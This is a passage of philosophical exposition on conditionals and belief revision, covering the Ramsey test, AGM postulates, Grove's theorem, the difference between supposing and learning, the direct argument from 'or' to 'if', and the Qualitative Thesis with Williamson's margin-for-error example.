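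Ramsey allowed a person to use only background facts that are compatible with P according to the laws she accepts. Suppose that Sally can jump four metres high. Given what we believe about her weight, human strength and gravity on Earth, she can't, so we have to set some of these beliefs aside. We might conclude that Sally is astonishingly strong, or that gravity is weaker than we thought. Ramsey did not explain how to choose. Another restriction concerns time. Suppose it didn't rain and Mary came to a meeting. When we judge "if it had rained, she would have come all the same", we may use only what happened before she set out. If we counted her presence at the meeting among the background facts, we would accept the conditional automatically.

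A plausibility ordering determines which old beliefs to keep when supposing that Sally can jump four metres. The believer keeps those that are still true in the most plausible worlds where she can. Ramsey left this choice to the judgement of the person reasoning.

Most philosophers have taken the Ramsey test to apply only to indicative conditionals. Robert Stalnaker read the footnote as covering only people with no opinion about P, and David Lewis, Allan Gibbard and Jonathan Bennett all denied that the test applies to counterfactuals. Some recent interpreters disagree, with good textual evidence. The footnote ends with the case of a person who is certain that P is false. Ramsey's main example of a disagreement is about what would have happened if someone had eaten the cake, and he makes no important distinction between this conditional and its indicative counterpart. In a 1928 note, "The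 Meaning of Hypothetical Propositions", he discusses conditionals with unfulfilled antecedents and explains that people care about them partly because they use them to state laws and to assign praise and blame. The first philosopher to cite the footnote, Roderick Chisholm in 1946, was writing about counterfactuals.

These interpreters admit that the essay contains a tension. Its account in terms of rules applies to antecedents that a person is certain are false, but conditional probability does not. They conclude that Ramsey was wrong to interpret degrees of belief in A given P as conditional probabilities. A single account of conditionals must also explain why a person can accept that someone else killed Kennedy if Oswald didn't, yet reject that someone else would have if Oswald hadn't. Ramsey could reply that Kennedy's death is a background fact for the indicative conditional but not for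 the counterfactual. But then his account relies mostly on context to distinguish the two, and he says little about how context does this.

### Stalnaker's three steps

Most philosophers now use the version of the Ramsey test that Stalnaker published in 1968. To test "if P, then A", you add P hypothetically to your beliefs, "make whatever adjustments are required to maintain consistency" without giving up P, and then consider whether A is true. The adjustments are the hard part if you disbelieve P, but none are needed if your beliefs leave P open.

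The first detective from the murder case shows why. She believes that exactly one of the three suspects is guilty, that the butler did it, and that the gardener and the cook didn't. Now she supposes that the butler didn't do it. Giving up her belief in his guilt isn't enough, because her remaining beliefs still imply that he did it. She must also give up her belief that the gardener is innocent or her belief that the cook is. Logic doesn't determine which, but her ordering ranks the world where the gardener did it as more plausible than the one where the cook did, so she gives up her belief that the gardener is innocent.

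Stalnaker himself used the steps to work out when a conditional is true, replacing the stock of hypothetical beliefs with the most similar P-world. A person then believes the conditional if it is true at each of her live worlds. This can differ from B(A | P), even when P is open. The second detective suspects the butler and the gardener equally and thinks the cook less likely. Suppose she also thinks that if the butler is guilty, the cook was standing by to do it in case the butler lost courage. Her ordering is unchanged, so she still believes "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". But when she moves from the live world where the butler is guilty to the most similar world where the butler isn't, the cook stepped in. That is the right way to judge "if the butler hadn't done it, the gardener would have", which she rejects. For the indicative conditional, she should compare all the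 P-worlds in a single ordering.

### The postulates of belief revision

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational person changes her beliefs. The theory, now called AGM after their initials, represents her beliefs by a belief set K, a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from it. K*P is the belief set that results from revising K by P. Under the Ramsey test, she should accept "if P, then A" exactly when A is in K*P.

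AGM lists postulates that any rational way of revising must satisfy, but it does not define K*P itself. In the table, Cn(X) is the set of everything that follows logically from X, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means "is included in". K ∪ {P} is K with P added and nothing removed.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K*P = Cn(K*P) | You believe whatever follows from your new beliefs. |
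| Success | P ∈ K*P | You believe P. |
| Inclusion | K*P ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {P}) | You believe only what follows from your old beliefs together with P. |
| Preservation | If not-P ∉ K, then K ⊆ K*P | If P was open, you give up no belief. |
| Consistency | If P is possible, K*P is consistent | You end up with a contradiction only if P is one. |
| Extensionality | If P and Q are equivalent, K*P = K*Q | The wording of P makes no difference. |
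| Superexpansion | K*(P and Q) ⊆ Cn(K*P ∪ {Q}) | Revising by "P and Q" gives you only what follows from K*P together with Q. |
| Subexpansion | If not-Q ∉ K*P, then K*P ⊆ K*(P and Q) | If Q is open after you revise by P, revising by "P and Q" keeps everything in K*P. |

When P is open, Inclusion and Preservation together imply that K*P contains exactly what follows from K and P. Ramsey's two people are in this situation, so they only have to add P and draw conclusions. When P is disbelieved, neither postulate constrains K*P. Preservation does not apply, and Inclusion excludes nothing, because K and P contradict each other and so every sentence follows from them.

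Inclusion also connects the Ramsey test with material implication. A follows from K together with P exactly when K contains P ⊃ A. So, as *Revision by Conditionals* (2020) points out, someone who uses the Ramsey test and revises in accordance with Inclusion accepts "if P, then A" only if she believes P ⊃ A.

Subexpansion is Rational Monotonicity in another notation, and Preservation is its special case where P is trivially true. Anyone who agrees with Stalnaker about the nationalities of Verdi, Bizet and Satie has to reject Subexpansion.

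Lindström and Rabinowicz challenge Preservation with the case of a district attorney who considers a suspect's guilt well established and then finds evidence that points the other way without proving innocence. The evidence is logically consistent with everything the attorney believes, yet the attorney reasonably stops believing that the suspect is guilty. A defender of Preservation can reply that the attorney must have believed no such evidence would turn up, so Preservation does not apply. If the attorney had left such evidence open, it would have been present in some live world. The suspect was guilty in every live world, so the best worlds containing the evidence would have been worlds where the suspect is guilty, and the attorney would have kept the belief.

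The reply is harder to accept in another of their cases. Someone is certain that most swans are white but has no idea how many swans there are. She sees one black swan after another and eventually begins to wonder whether most swans are white. No number of black swans contradicts her original belief, because the total might be large enough for most to be white anyway. If she obeys Preservation, there must be a shortest run of black swans that she had ruled out in advance, and it's doubtful that ordinary people have beliefs that precise. The *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* answers counterexamples in general by saying that AGM describes rational revision, so people who revise differently are irrational. That is a fair answer to evidence of human error, but it doesn't help with the attorney or the swans, where the revision that breaks the postulate looks sensible.

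### Grove's theorem

These eight postulates correspond to Grove's spheres. Suppose a plausibility ordering has a person's live worlds at the top, any two worlds are comparable, and every possible P has most plausible worlds. If K*P consists of whatever is true in all the most plausible P-worlds, then * satisfies all eight postulates. Conversely, if a way of revising a consistent K satisfies all eight, some ordering of this kind produces it.

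An ordering satisfies the main postulates. Success holds because the most plausible P-worlds are P-worlds, and Consistency holds because there is at least one such world if P is possible. If P is open, it is true in some of the live worlds, and these are the most plausible P-worlds. Preservation holds because everything true in all the live worlds is still true in all of these worlds. Inclusion holds because anything true in all of these worlds follows from the old beliefs and P.

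The converse is more surprising, because no ordering appears in the postulates. We can recover one from how the person revises by carefully chosen propositions. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, and for any two of them, u and v, some sentence is true in just those two. We count u as at least as plausible as v if u is live after she revises by that sentence. If the first detective revises by "it was the gardener or the cook", only the gardener's world is live, so it is more plausible than the cook's. Success and Consistency ensure that at least one of the two worlds is live after the revision, so any two worlds are comparable.

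We still have to show that the ordering is transitive. Superexpansion and Subexpansion together imply that if Q is open after revising by P, then the worlds live after revising by "P and Q" are exactly those live after revising by P in which Q is true. Now suppose that u is at least as plausible as v, and v is at least as plausible as w. Let the person revise by a sentence true in just these three worlds.

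If u is live afterwards, it is also live when she narrows the choice to u and w, so u is at least as plausible as w, as required. Suppose u is not live. If v were live, narrowing the choice to u and v would leave only v, which contradicts the assumption that u is at least as plausible as v. So v is not live either, and only w is. But then narrowing the choice to v and w would leave only w, which contradicts the assumption that v is at least as plausible as w. Hence u must be live. Similar reasoning shows that the worlds live after she revises by any P are the most plausible P-worlds in this ordering.

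So A is in K*P exactly when B(A | P) holds. A person who applies the Ramsey test, and whose revisions obey the postulates, accepts just the conditionals she believes under the plausibility definition. Researchers now often start from the ordering rather than the postulates. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* defines standard revision this way before considering weaker kinds. The theorem gives one ordering for each belief set but does not connect these orderings, so the theory does not determine how repeated revision should work, as Spohn objected.

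An ordering can satisfy all eight postulates without being sensible. Suppose someone puts all her live worlds at rank 0 and every other world at rank 1. When she discovers that something she believed is false, all the worlds in which the discovery is true are equally plausible to her, so she keeps only the beliefs that follow from the discovery. If she believed her keys were in her coat and finds that they aren't, she no longer has an opinion about who she is or whether the Earth is round.

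### Where an ordering might come from

The first detective and her colleague had the same plain beliefs but different orderings. *Revision by Conditionals* reports wide agreement that forbidding this would be too restrictive. So the ordering contains information that K does not, and something other than K has to explain it.

Ramsey's general rules might explain a person's conditional beliefs. If I hold that dry matches light when struck, I will find worlds where a struck dry match fails to light less plausible than worlds where it lights. Probabilities might also explain conditional beliefs. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* considers a person who has a degree of confidence in every proposition and a rule for which propositions to accept given those degrees. She believes A given P if she would accept A under that rule after conditioning her probabilities on P.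 This explains her conditional beliefs without assuming a plausibility ordering, though they do not always match one.

Bonanno derives changes of belief from beliefs about conditionals. In *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, Bonanno (2023) studies contraction, in which a person gives up a belief without adopting its negation. For example, a defendant's confession leads a prosecutor to believe that he is guilty. When she learns that the police extorted the confession, she stops believing that he is guilty but does not conclude that he is innocent.

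In Bonanno's models, each world comes with a Stalnaker–Lewis selection function, which picks out the closest worlds where a given proposition is true. When a person gives up the belief that P, she keeps those of her beliefs A for which she believes "if not-P, then A". A prosecutor who gives up the belief that the defendant is guilty still believes that he signed a confession, because she believes that he signed one even if he is innocent. Bonanno shows that, when the selection function has certain natural properties, this procedure yields exactly the contractions that satisfy the AGM postulates.

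The result extends to revision through Levi's proposal that we revise by P by first giving up not-P and then adding P. A person then believes A exactly when she still believes P ⊃ A after the first step. By Bonanno's rule, she still believes P ⊃ A if she believed it to begin with and also believed that it holds if P. If P is true, P ⊃ A is equivalent to A, so A is in K*P exactly when she believes both P ⊃ A and the conditional "if P, then A".

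This reverses the usual order of explanation. In the Ramsey test, a person's readiness to revise explains which conditionals she accepts, whereas here the conditionals she believes explain how she revises. The mathematics works in both directions, so it doesn't settle which is more basic, but it does limit what "closest" can mean. The second detective has no belief that the butler did it, so when asked to give up that belief she should change nothing, and should still believe that the cook is innocent. Under Bonanno's rule, she may do so only if she believes that if the butler is innocent, the cook is too. She would not believe this if closeness depended on what the suspects would have done and the cook was standing by. So when an antecedent is open, the closest worlds must be ones she hasn't ruled out, and closeness depends on her beliefs as well as on how the worlds resemble each other.

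### Supposing and learning

Many statements of the Ramsey test are framed in terms of learning. Lindström and Rabinowicz, for instance, explain it by asking what a person would have reason to accept if she learned that P. This works for the conditional about Oswald, since someone who learned that Oswald didn't kill Kennedy would conclude that somebody else did.

If we take the Ramsey test to be about learning, it fails for conditionals like the logician Richmond Thomason's "if my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it". Suppose that Tom trusts his partner Sally, who is extremely clever. Tom can sensibly say "if Sally is deceiving me, I will never believe it". But if he learned that she was deceiving him, he would believe it at once and stop thinking that he never would, so by this test he should reject the conditional. Willer cites two similar examples from the time of Ronald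 Reagan's presidency. Lewis's was "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it", and Frank Jackson's was that if Reagan is bald, nobody outside his immediate family knows.

A plausibility ordering gives the right answer as long as the worlds include facts about Tom's beliefs as well as facts about Sally.

| World | Rank for Tom |
|---|---|
| Sally is honest, and Tom never believes that she is deceiving him. | 0 |
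| Sally is deceiving Tom, and he never believes it. | 1 |
| Sally is deceiving Tom, and he finds out. | 2 |

To suppose that Sally is deceiving him, Tom crosses out the world at rank 0. In the most plausible remaining world he never believes that she is deceiving him, so he accepts the conditional. Supposing this does not change what he believes in any of these worlds. To find out what he would think after learning of the deception, he has to suppose both that Sally is deceiving him and that he has found out, which leaves only the world at rank 2. The same ordering therefore represents both supposing and learning, as long as we keep the two antecedents distinct.

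When a person learns P, it also becomes true that she believes P. The *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* notes that AGM leaves out whatever becomes true because of the revision itself. This omission is harmless for beliefs about hens or murderers, but not for beliefs about one's own beliefs. Suppose Zoe hears clucking from the yard. She has no opinion about whether there is a dog, and she knows that she has none. Preservation implies that after revising by "there is a dog", she should still believe that she has no opinion. This is correct if she has only supposed that there is a dog, but absurd if she has seen one.

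Zoe's case also shows how a person can suppose something she could never believe. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to assert "it's raining, but I don't believe it", even though such a sentence is often true. For Zoe, "there is a dog, and I do not now believe that there is" is true in one of her live worlds, so she can suppose it. But she cannot believe it. If it were true in all her live worlds, there would be a dog in all of them, so she would believe that there was a dog. If she was aware of what she believed, she would also believe that she believed it, which contradicts the second half of the sentence.

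Levi rejected this separation of supposing from believing. He held that the state a person reaches by supposing P is the state of full belief she would be in if she added P to her beliefs. He argued that this is why supposing is useful. People suppose that they will choose an option before they choose it, and this helps only if the supposition is a reliable guide to what they would then believe.

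Willer replies with a proof that the two states cannot always be the same. Suppose that Tom accepts "if Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it". By the Ramsey test, the state he reaches by supposing that she is deceiving him contains "I do not believe that Sally is deceiving me". By Success, it also contains "Sally is deceiving me". If Tom could actually be in this state of belief, and was aware of his own beliefs, it would also contain "I believe that Sally is deceiving me". It would then be inconsistent, even though what Tom supposed is possible. To avoid the conclusion, one has to say that Tom should never accept the conditional, or that he can be unaware of his own beliefs. A weaker form of Levi's point about usefulness still holds, since the two states can differ only on matters that depend on what the person believes.

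Willer thinks that such cases also refute modus ponens, the rule that we can infer A from P and "if P, then A". Tom accepts that if Sally is deceiving him, he does not believe it. Willer holds that Tom must also accept the negation of the Moorean sentence "Sally is deceiving me and I do not believe it". If the conditional implies the material conditional P ⊃ A, these two claims together imply that Sally is not deceiving him. But Sally's cleverness is no evidence of her honesty, so Willer rejects the step from the conditional to P ⊃ A.

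On the plausibility account, the mistake is the premise that Tom must accept the negation of the Moorean sentence. Willer infers this from the fact that Tom could never accept the sentence itself, but it does not follow. If Tom leaves open whether Sally is deceiving him, then in some of his live worlds she is deceiving him and he does not believe it. He cannot believe that he is in such a world, but he has not ruled it out, so he does not believe the negation. If he has ruled it out, he already thinks that Sally is honest, and the argument gives him no new belief.

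On what Swanson calls the standard analysis, a person who supposes P temporarily accepts P and reasons as she would if she believed it. Accepting P here means treating it as true for some reason. In *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, Swanson imagines someone with inconclusive evidence of rain. She reasons that if it is raining and she does not accept that it is, she will leave without the umbrella and get wet. If it is not raining and she accepts that it is, she will waste a little time looking for the umbrella. So she decides to look. Her reasoning is good, but it involves supposing that it is raining and that she does not accept that it is. On the standard analysis, she then accepts a contradiction, because she knows what she is supposing and so also accepts that she accepts that it is raining.

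Swanson's solution is that people keep what they suppose separate from their awareness of supposing it. Someone who supposes that it's raining accepts that it's raining so that she can reason from it. Because she notices what she is doing, she also accepts that she accepts it, but she doesn't use this second acceptance in her reasoning. She does use her earlier beliefs, because she couldn't reason without them. Swanson adds that if people didn't keep the two separate, asking you to suppose that it's raining would be the same as asking you to suppose that it's raining and you believe it. In terms of possible worlds, the person supposing rules out the worlds where it isn't raining, but not the worlds where she isn't supposing that it is.

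Learning can also differ from supposing for a reason unrelated to beliefs about oneself. Vann McGee described a person who hears from a trusted source both that P is true and that if P is false, A is true. Suppose a guide tells some hikers that the bridge is open, and that if it isn't, there is a ford downstream. When the hikers find the bridge closed, they have reason to distrust the guide and therefore to doubt that there is a ford. McGee took such cases to be counterexamples to the Ramsey test, since the hikers accepted the conditional and then learned its antecedent without accepting its consequent. Critics have answered that the guide was hedging. In their view, she allowed for the possibility that the bridge was closed, so her mistake about it does not discredit what she said about the ford.

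### Ramsey, Moore and God

In *Ramsey + Moore = God*, Chalmers and Hájek use the difference between supposing and learning to argue briefly against a common version of the test. On this version, "if P, then A" is acceptable to a person exactly when, if she were to accept P and consider A, she would accept A. They apply it to two kinds of conditional.

The first conditional is "if P, then I believe P". If you accept P but deny that you believe it, you are committed to "P, and I do not believe P", the sort of sentence Moore showed to be absurd. Chalmers and Hájek consider it irrational for similar reasons to accept P and suspend judgement about whether you believe it. So if you are rational and accept P, you will also accept that you believe P, and by the Ramsey test you should accept "if P, then I believe P". Since P can be anything, you should accept every conditional of this form, and therefore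 accept that you believe every truth and are omniscient.

To test "if I believe P, then P", you suppose that you accept that you believe P and consider whether P is true. Denying P would commit you to "not-P, and I believe P", which is equally absurd, and suspending judgement is again no better. So a rational person accepts P, and by the test she accepts "if I believe P, then P" for every P, which means she should accept that she is infallible. Together, the two results mean that every rational person should consider herself both omniscient and infallible.

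Willer agrees that this refutes the test as Chalmers and Hájek formulate it, but says that Ramsey had a different test in mind. Ramsey's two people add P hypothetically, without accepting it. If we read the test as being about supposing P, neither conclusion follows. Let P be the proposition that the number of stars is even. You have no opinion about this, and you know that you don't. The number is even in some of your live worlds and odd in others, but there is no live world in which you believe it is even. So when you suppose that it is even, you still do not believe that you believe it, and you reject "if the number of stars is even, I believe that it is".

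The conditional about infallibility fails when you suppose that you have a belief you don't have. For example, you don't believe that the Moon is made of cheese. In the most plausible worlds where you do believe it, you have been misled or have lost your mind, and the Moon is still made of rock. So you reject "if I believe that the Moon is made of cheese, then it is". For a belief that you have and know you have, such as that the Earth is round, you accept the corresponding conditional, because the Earth is round in all your live worlds. Accepting it doesn't commit you to infallibility, since you accept it only because you already believe that the Earth is round.

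Chalmers and Hájek suggest a different remedy, based on the next sentence of the footnote, on which "if P, then A" is acceptable when the conditional probability of A given P is high. This also gives the right results, since you are very unlikely to believe that the number of stars is even, given that it is even. But Leitgeb (2010), in *God 2 Moore = Ramsey*, argues that supposition solves the problem, rather than probability. If we take the probability of A given P to be how confident you would be of A if you came to accept P, similar difficulties return. It has to be your confidence in A on the supposition that P, and once we allow suppositions, a test without probabilities works too. Leitgeb still regards the version that Chalmers and Hájek attack as a good approximation that is useful in many contexts. It gives the right result for the butler and the gardener, whose guilt does not depend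 on what the detective believes.

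## When the antecedent is open, the two beliefs coincide

Someone who leaves P open can suppose it most easily, because she only has to set aside the live worlds in which P is false. She believes "if P, then A" exactly when she believes the material implication P ⊃ A. This is why material implication can look like a good account of "if" until we consider antecedents that people disbelieve.

### Two short proofs

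Anyone who believes A given P also believes P ⊃ A. If P is false in one of her live worlds, P ⊃ A is true there regardless of A. If P is true in a live world, that world is one of the most plausible P-worlds, because no world is more plausible than a live one. Since she believes A given P, A is true in that world, and so is P ⊃ A. P ⊃ A is therefore true in every live world, so she believes it. The proof works whether or not P is open, and even if some worlds are incomparable.

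The converse holds if P is open. Suppose she leaves P open and believes P ⊃ A. Then P is true in at least one live world. The most plausible P-worlds are at least as plausible as that one, so they are live too. P ⊃ A is true in every live world, including these. Since P is also true in them, so is A. Hence she believes A given P.

We can read off the same results from ranks. A person believes P ⊃ A when no live world makes P true and A false, that is, when

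0 < rank(P and not-A).

If P is possible, she believes A given P when

rank(P and A) < rank(P and not-A).

No rank is below 0, so whenever the condition for conditional belief holds, the condition for believing P ⊃ A holds too. If P is open, it has rank 0, so at least one of "P and A" and "P and not-A" has rank 0. If she also believes P ⊃ A, "P and not-A" has a rank above 0, so "P and A" has rank 0 and the condition for conditional belief holds.

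In the theory of belief revision, the step from B(A | P) to P ⊃ A corresponds to the postulate of Inclusion, as the previous section explained. The converse step corresponds to Preservation. If P is open, K*P keeps everything in K, including P ⊃ A. K*P also contains P, so it contains A.

Giving up Preservation therefore means giving up the step from believing the material implication back to believing the conditional. The district attorney from the previous section believes that the suspect is guilty, and so believes the material implication "there is evidence pointing the other way ⊃ the suspect is guilty". But if the attorney leaves open that there is such evidence and would stop believing the suspect is guilty on finding it, the attorney does not believe "if there is such evidence, the suspect is guilty". Someone who cannot compare the plausibility of all her worlds may also believe the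 material implication without believing the conditional.

If any two worlds are comparable in plausibility, believing P ⊃ A and believing A given P can differ only when the person disbelieves P. When they differ, she believes P ⊃ A without believing A given P. If she already believes P, each belief amounts to believing A.

Some inference patterns that fail for conditional belief in general also hold when the antecedents are open. Suppose someone believes "if P, then A". She then believes P ⊃ A, which is equivalent to not-A ⊃ not-P, so if not-A is open, she also believes "if not-A, then not-P". Chains of conditionals work the same way. If she believes "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then A", she believes P ⊃ A, and if P is open, she believes "if P, then A".

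### From "or" to "if"

The best-known inference of this kind goes from the disjunction "the butler or the gardener did it" to the conditional "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". *Indicative Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1975) calls this the direct argument. Its premise is equivalent to the material implication "the butler didn't do it ⊃ the gardener did", so the argument moves from P ⊃ A to "if P, then A".

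The inference from "P or A" to "if not P, then A" is hard to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bag with two balls, x and y. All you know about their colours is that at least one ball is red. This is enough to know that if x isn't red, y is. Of the four possibilities, you have ruled out only the one in which neither ball is red, so if x isn't red, y must be.

Conditional proof also seems to support the argument. Under this rule of logic, if A follows from a premise together with P, then "if P, then A" follows from the premise alone. "The butler or the gardener did it" and "the butler didn't do it" together imply "the gardener did it". So by conditional proof, the disjunction alone implies "if the butler didn't do it, then the gardener did".

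But suppose the direct argument is valid, in the sense that its premise cannot be true without its conclusion being true. Then P ⊃ A entails "if P, then A". The converse entailment is much less controversial, since it follows from modus ponens. The conditional would then be true in exactly the same worlds as P ⊃ A, and would have all the oddities of material implication. For example, Stalnaker considers the argument "the butler did it; therefore, if he didn't, the gardener did". Its premise entails that the butler or the gardener did it, so if the direct argument is valid, this one is too, even though nobody finds it persuasive.

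Cariani argues in *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* that rejecting modus ponens would not avoid this result. Philosophers have proposed several counterexamples to modus ponens, but these usually involve conditionals whose parts contain words like "might" or further conditionals. They leave modus ponens intact for plain conditionals, such as the one about the butler and the gardener, which would still be equivalent to material implications.

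### Believing the disjunction for the wrong reason

The inference works for the second detective, who suspects the butler and the gardener equally. She believes that one of them did it and leaves open that the butler didn't, so by the second proof she also believes that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did.

The first detective believes that the butler did it, so she also believes "the butler or the cook did it". If the direct argument always preserved belief, she would have to believe "if the butler didn't do it, the cook did". She doesn't, because she would suspect the gardener next. She believes the disjunction only because she believes the butler did it, and she gives up that belief when she supposes that he didn't.

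She accepts both steps of the original argument, since she believes "the butler or the gardener did it" and "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". But she believes the conditional because she ranks the gardener above the cook. Her colleague, who ranks the cook above the gardener, believes the same disjunction and rejects the conditional.

Conditional proof fails for the same reason. The rule requires the premise to remain available after we add P. If we believe the premise only because we believe not-P, supposing P may make us give up the premise.

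In ordinary conversation this problem rarely arises for the person who hears the disjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who is sure that John is in the pub and knows that he never goes near libraries, but who, when asked where John is, unhelpfully answers that he is in the pub or the library. The hearer assumes that the speaker doesn't know which, and concludes that if John isn't in the pub, he is in the library. This is sensible for the hearer, who leaves open that John isn't in the pub. The speaker also believes the disjunction, but can reasonably reject the conditional.

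### Reasonable inference

Stalnaker concluded that the direct argument is invalid but reasonable. An inference is reasonable if, whenever someone could appropriately assert or suppose its premises, anyone who accepts them is committed to its conclusion. Unlike validity, which concerns only whether the propositions are true, reasonableness also depends on what speakers take for granted.

Stalnaker's context set is the set of all worlds compatible with what the participants in a conversation take for granted. When someone asserts something and the others accept it, they remove the worlds in which it is false. Cariani turns the definition into a test. We assert the premises one after another in any context where they would be appropriate, and check whether the conclusion is true in every world that remains.

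Stalnaker held that "if P, then A" is true in a world when A is true in the closest P-world. On this view the direct argument is invalid. Suppose that the butler did it, and that in the closest world where he didn't, the cook did. Then "the butler or the gardener did it" is true, but "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" is false.

To show that the argument is nevertheless reasonable, Stalnaker relied on two principles about conversation:

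- A disjunction is appropriate only if the context leaves open that either part is true without the other. Otherwise, the speaker could simply have asserted one of them.
- When we evaluate an indicative conditional at a world in the context set, the closest P-world is also in the context set, provided that the set contains any P-worlds. For example, suppose everyone accepts that the murderer used an ice pick, and nobody knows whether the butler did it. Then they also accept that if the butler did it, he used an ice pick.

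Suppose someone appropriately asserts that the butler or the gardener did it, and the others agree. At least one of the two is then guilty in every world left in the context set. Because the assertion was appropriate, the set includes a world where the gardener is guilty and the butler is not. So for any world in the set, the closest world where the butler is innocent is also in the set, and in that world the gardener did it. The conditional "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" is therefore true throughout the context set.

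The closeness principle has the same role as Preservation has for a single believer, but it uses the context set instead of her live worlds. The disjunction principle excludes people like the first detective, who could not appropriately say "the butler or the cook did it" if the speakers already took the butler's guilt for granted.

Stalnaker pointed out that when the antecedent is open, accepting a conditional coincides with accepting the corresponding material implication, but denying one does not coincide with denying the other. Suppose I know that I didn't do it but don't know whether the butler did. I can deny "if the butler didn't do it, I did" without being able to deny the material implication, "the butler did it or I did". I may even think the material implication is probably true, because I think the butler probably did it.

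He also used the distinction to diagnose an argument for fatalism, taken from the philosopher Michael Dummett. During an air raid in wartime Britain, someone reasons as follows. Either I will be killed or I won't. If I will be, I will be killed even if I take precautions, so precautions are ineffective. If I won't be, I will survive even if I take none, so precautions are unnecessary. Either way, precautions are pointless.

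Each half of the argument is reasonable. Someone who believed she would be killed, and had not decided whether to take precautions, would believe that she would be killed if she took them. But we can combine the two halves in this way only if each is valid, and neither is. The person in the raid has no belief about whether she will be killed. In some of her live worlds, she takes precautions and survives, so she does not believe "if I take precautions, I will be killed".

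Stalnaker's solution has a drawback. As Cariani observes, whenever people learn something and the context set shrinks, the principle about closeness requires a new similarity ordering, in which all the worlds still in the set are closer to each other than to any world outside it. This is odd if closeness is only a matter of resemblance, but Bonanno's results already suggested a kind of closeness that depends partly on belief. Cariani also shows that the general strategy doesn't depend on closest worlds. If "if P, then A" meant that P ⊃ A is true throughout the context set, the direct argument would still be invalid but reasonable.

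Djordjevic (2020) offers a different diagnosis, based on the distinction between arguments that preserve truth and arguments that preserve validity. He thinks the direct argument and the argument for fatalism both get their force from a confusion between arguments and conditionals. He claims his distinctions also apply to some counterfactual cases that Stalnaker's notion does not cover.

### The Qualitative Thesis

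In *The Qualitative Thesis*, Boylan and Schultheis (2022) defend a principle about individual people that resembles the result of the two proofs: if you are not sure that P is false, you are sure of "if P, then A" exactly when you are sure of P ⊃ A. The principle is meant for certainty, and it can fail if belief requires only high probability.

They give two arguments that the two beliefs coincide when P is open. One combines modus ponens with the direct argument. If modus ponens is valid, "if P, then A" entails P ⊃ A, so anyone who is sure of the conditional should be sure of the material implication. If the direct argument is reasonable, then someone who is sure of P ⊃ A and leaves P open is sure of the conditional.

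The other argument starts from probability. Suppose you draw a card at random from a standard pack. How likely is it that the card is a jack if it is red? Most people answer 1/13, because two of the 26 red cards are jacks. This is the conditional probability of a jack given a red card. Boylan and Schultheis take such examples to support Stalnaker's Thesis, the claim that the probability of "if P, then A" equals the probability of A given P whenever P's probability is above zero.

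Suppose that being sure of something means giving it probability 1. By Stalnaker's Thesis, if P has a positive probability, you are sure of "if P, then A" exactly when the probability of A given P is 1. That happens exactly when "P and not-A" has probability 0, or equivalently, when P ⊃ A has probability 1. The argument therefore needs only the probability-1 case of Stalnaker's Thesis.

The Qualitative Thesis goes beyond the two proofs because it requires the conditional P > A to be a proposition, true or false in each world, that a person can be sure of like any other. B(A | P) requires no such proposition. Boylan and Schultheis work with a theory on which P > A is true in a world when A is true in all the closest P-worlds. They assume that every P-world is among the P-worlds closest to itself, so P > A entails P ⊃ A. The reverse step, from being sure of P ⊃ A to being sure of P > A, holds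 exactly when closeness satisfies Stalnaker's constraint, with the person's live worlds in place of the context set. This constraint requires that, if P is open, the P-worlds closest to any live world are also live.

### A tree of uncertain height

This constraint causes trouble when being sure requires a margin for error. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Attitudes, Conditionals and Margins for Error*, credit Ben Holguín with noticing the problem. They illustrate it with an example from Timothy Williamson, in which Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. If it is 100 inches tall, he can reasonably be sure that it isn't 200 inches, but his eyesight is too poor for him to be sure that it isn't 101. Suppose that he leaves open every height less than 10 inches from the true one, and consider three possible heights.

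| True height | Which of the three heights he leaves open |
|---|---|
| 100 inches | 100 and 108 |
| 108 inches | 100, 108 and 116 |
| 116 inches | 108 and 116 |

Let P be the proposition that the tree is 100 or 116 inches tall. P is open for Magoo in all three worlds. If the tree is 100 inches tall, he has ruled out 116, so he is sure of the material implication "P ⊃ it is 100 inches tall". By the Qualitative Thesis, he is also sure of "if P, it is 100 inches tall". This conditional must then be true in every world he leaves open, including the one where the tree is 108 inches tall.

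If the tree is 116 inches tall, the same reasoning makes Magoo sure of "if P, it is 116 inches tall". He also leaves open that it is 108 inches tall, so this conditional must be true in the 108-inch world too. But the two conditionals contradict each other there, because Magoo leaves P open in that world and the tree cannot be both 100 and 116 inches tall. The same problem arises for margins other than 10 inches, since we can always find three heights related in this way.

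One reply is that the example is too simple. The conflict doesn't arise in Williamson's more detailed model, which distinguishes the tree's real height from its apparent height and assumes that Magoo always knows exactly how tall the tree looks. Boylan and Schultheis argue that anyone who believes in margins for error should reject this assumption, since people can also be slightly wrong about how things look to them. If Magoo can be sure of the apparent height only to within 6 inches, and the original margin is 10 inches, the conflict returns for trees whose real and apparent heights are both 102, 108 or 114 inches.

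Another way to avoid the conflict is to deny that being sure requires a margin for error. In the example, Magoo is sometimes sure of something without being sure that he is sure of it. When the tree is 100 inches tall, he is sure that it isn't 116. But he leaves open that it is 108, in which case he would not be sure that it isn't 116. If people were always sure about what they are and aren't sure of, any two states of mind that shared a live world would share all their live worlds, and the conflict could not arise. Many models of belief assume such certainty, but it is doubtful for people with ordinary eyesight and memory.

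Holguín accepts the margin for error and therefore rejects the Qualitative Thesis. Boylan and Schultheis keep both by changing the account of "if".

The plausibility account avoids the conflict without this change. Magoo can have a different ordering in each world. If the tree is 100 or 116 inches tall, he finds its actual height the more plausible of the two heights in P. If it is 108 inches tall, he can't rule out either height in P, so he believes neither conditional. B(A | P) describes Magoo's state of mind in each world, so it doesn't require any conditional to be true in the 108-inch world. The conflict arises only if we also treat the conditional as a proposition whose truth in that world doesn't depend on what Magoo is sure of.

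### Whose information counts

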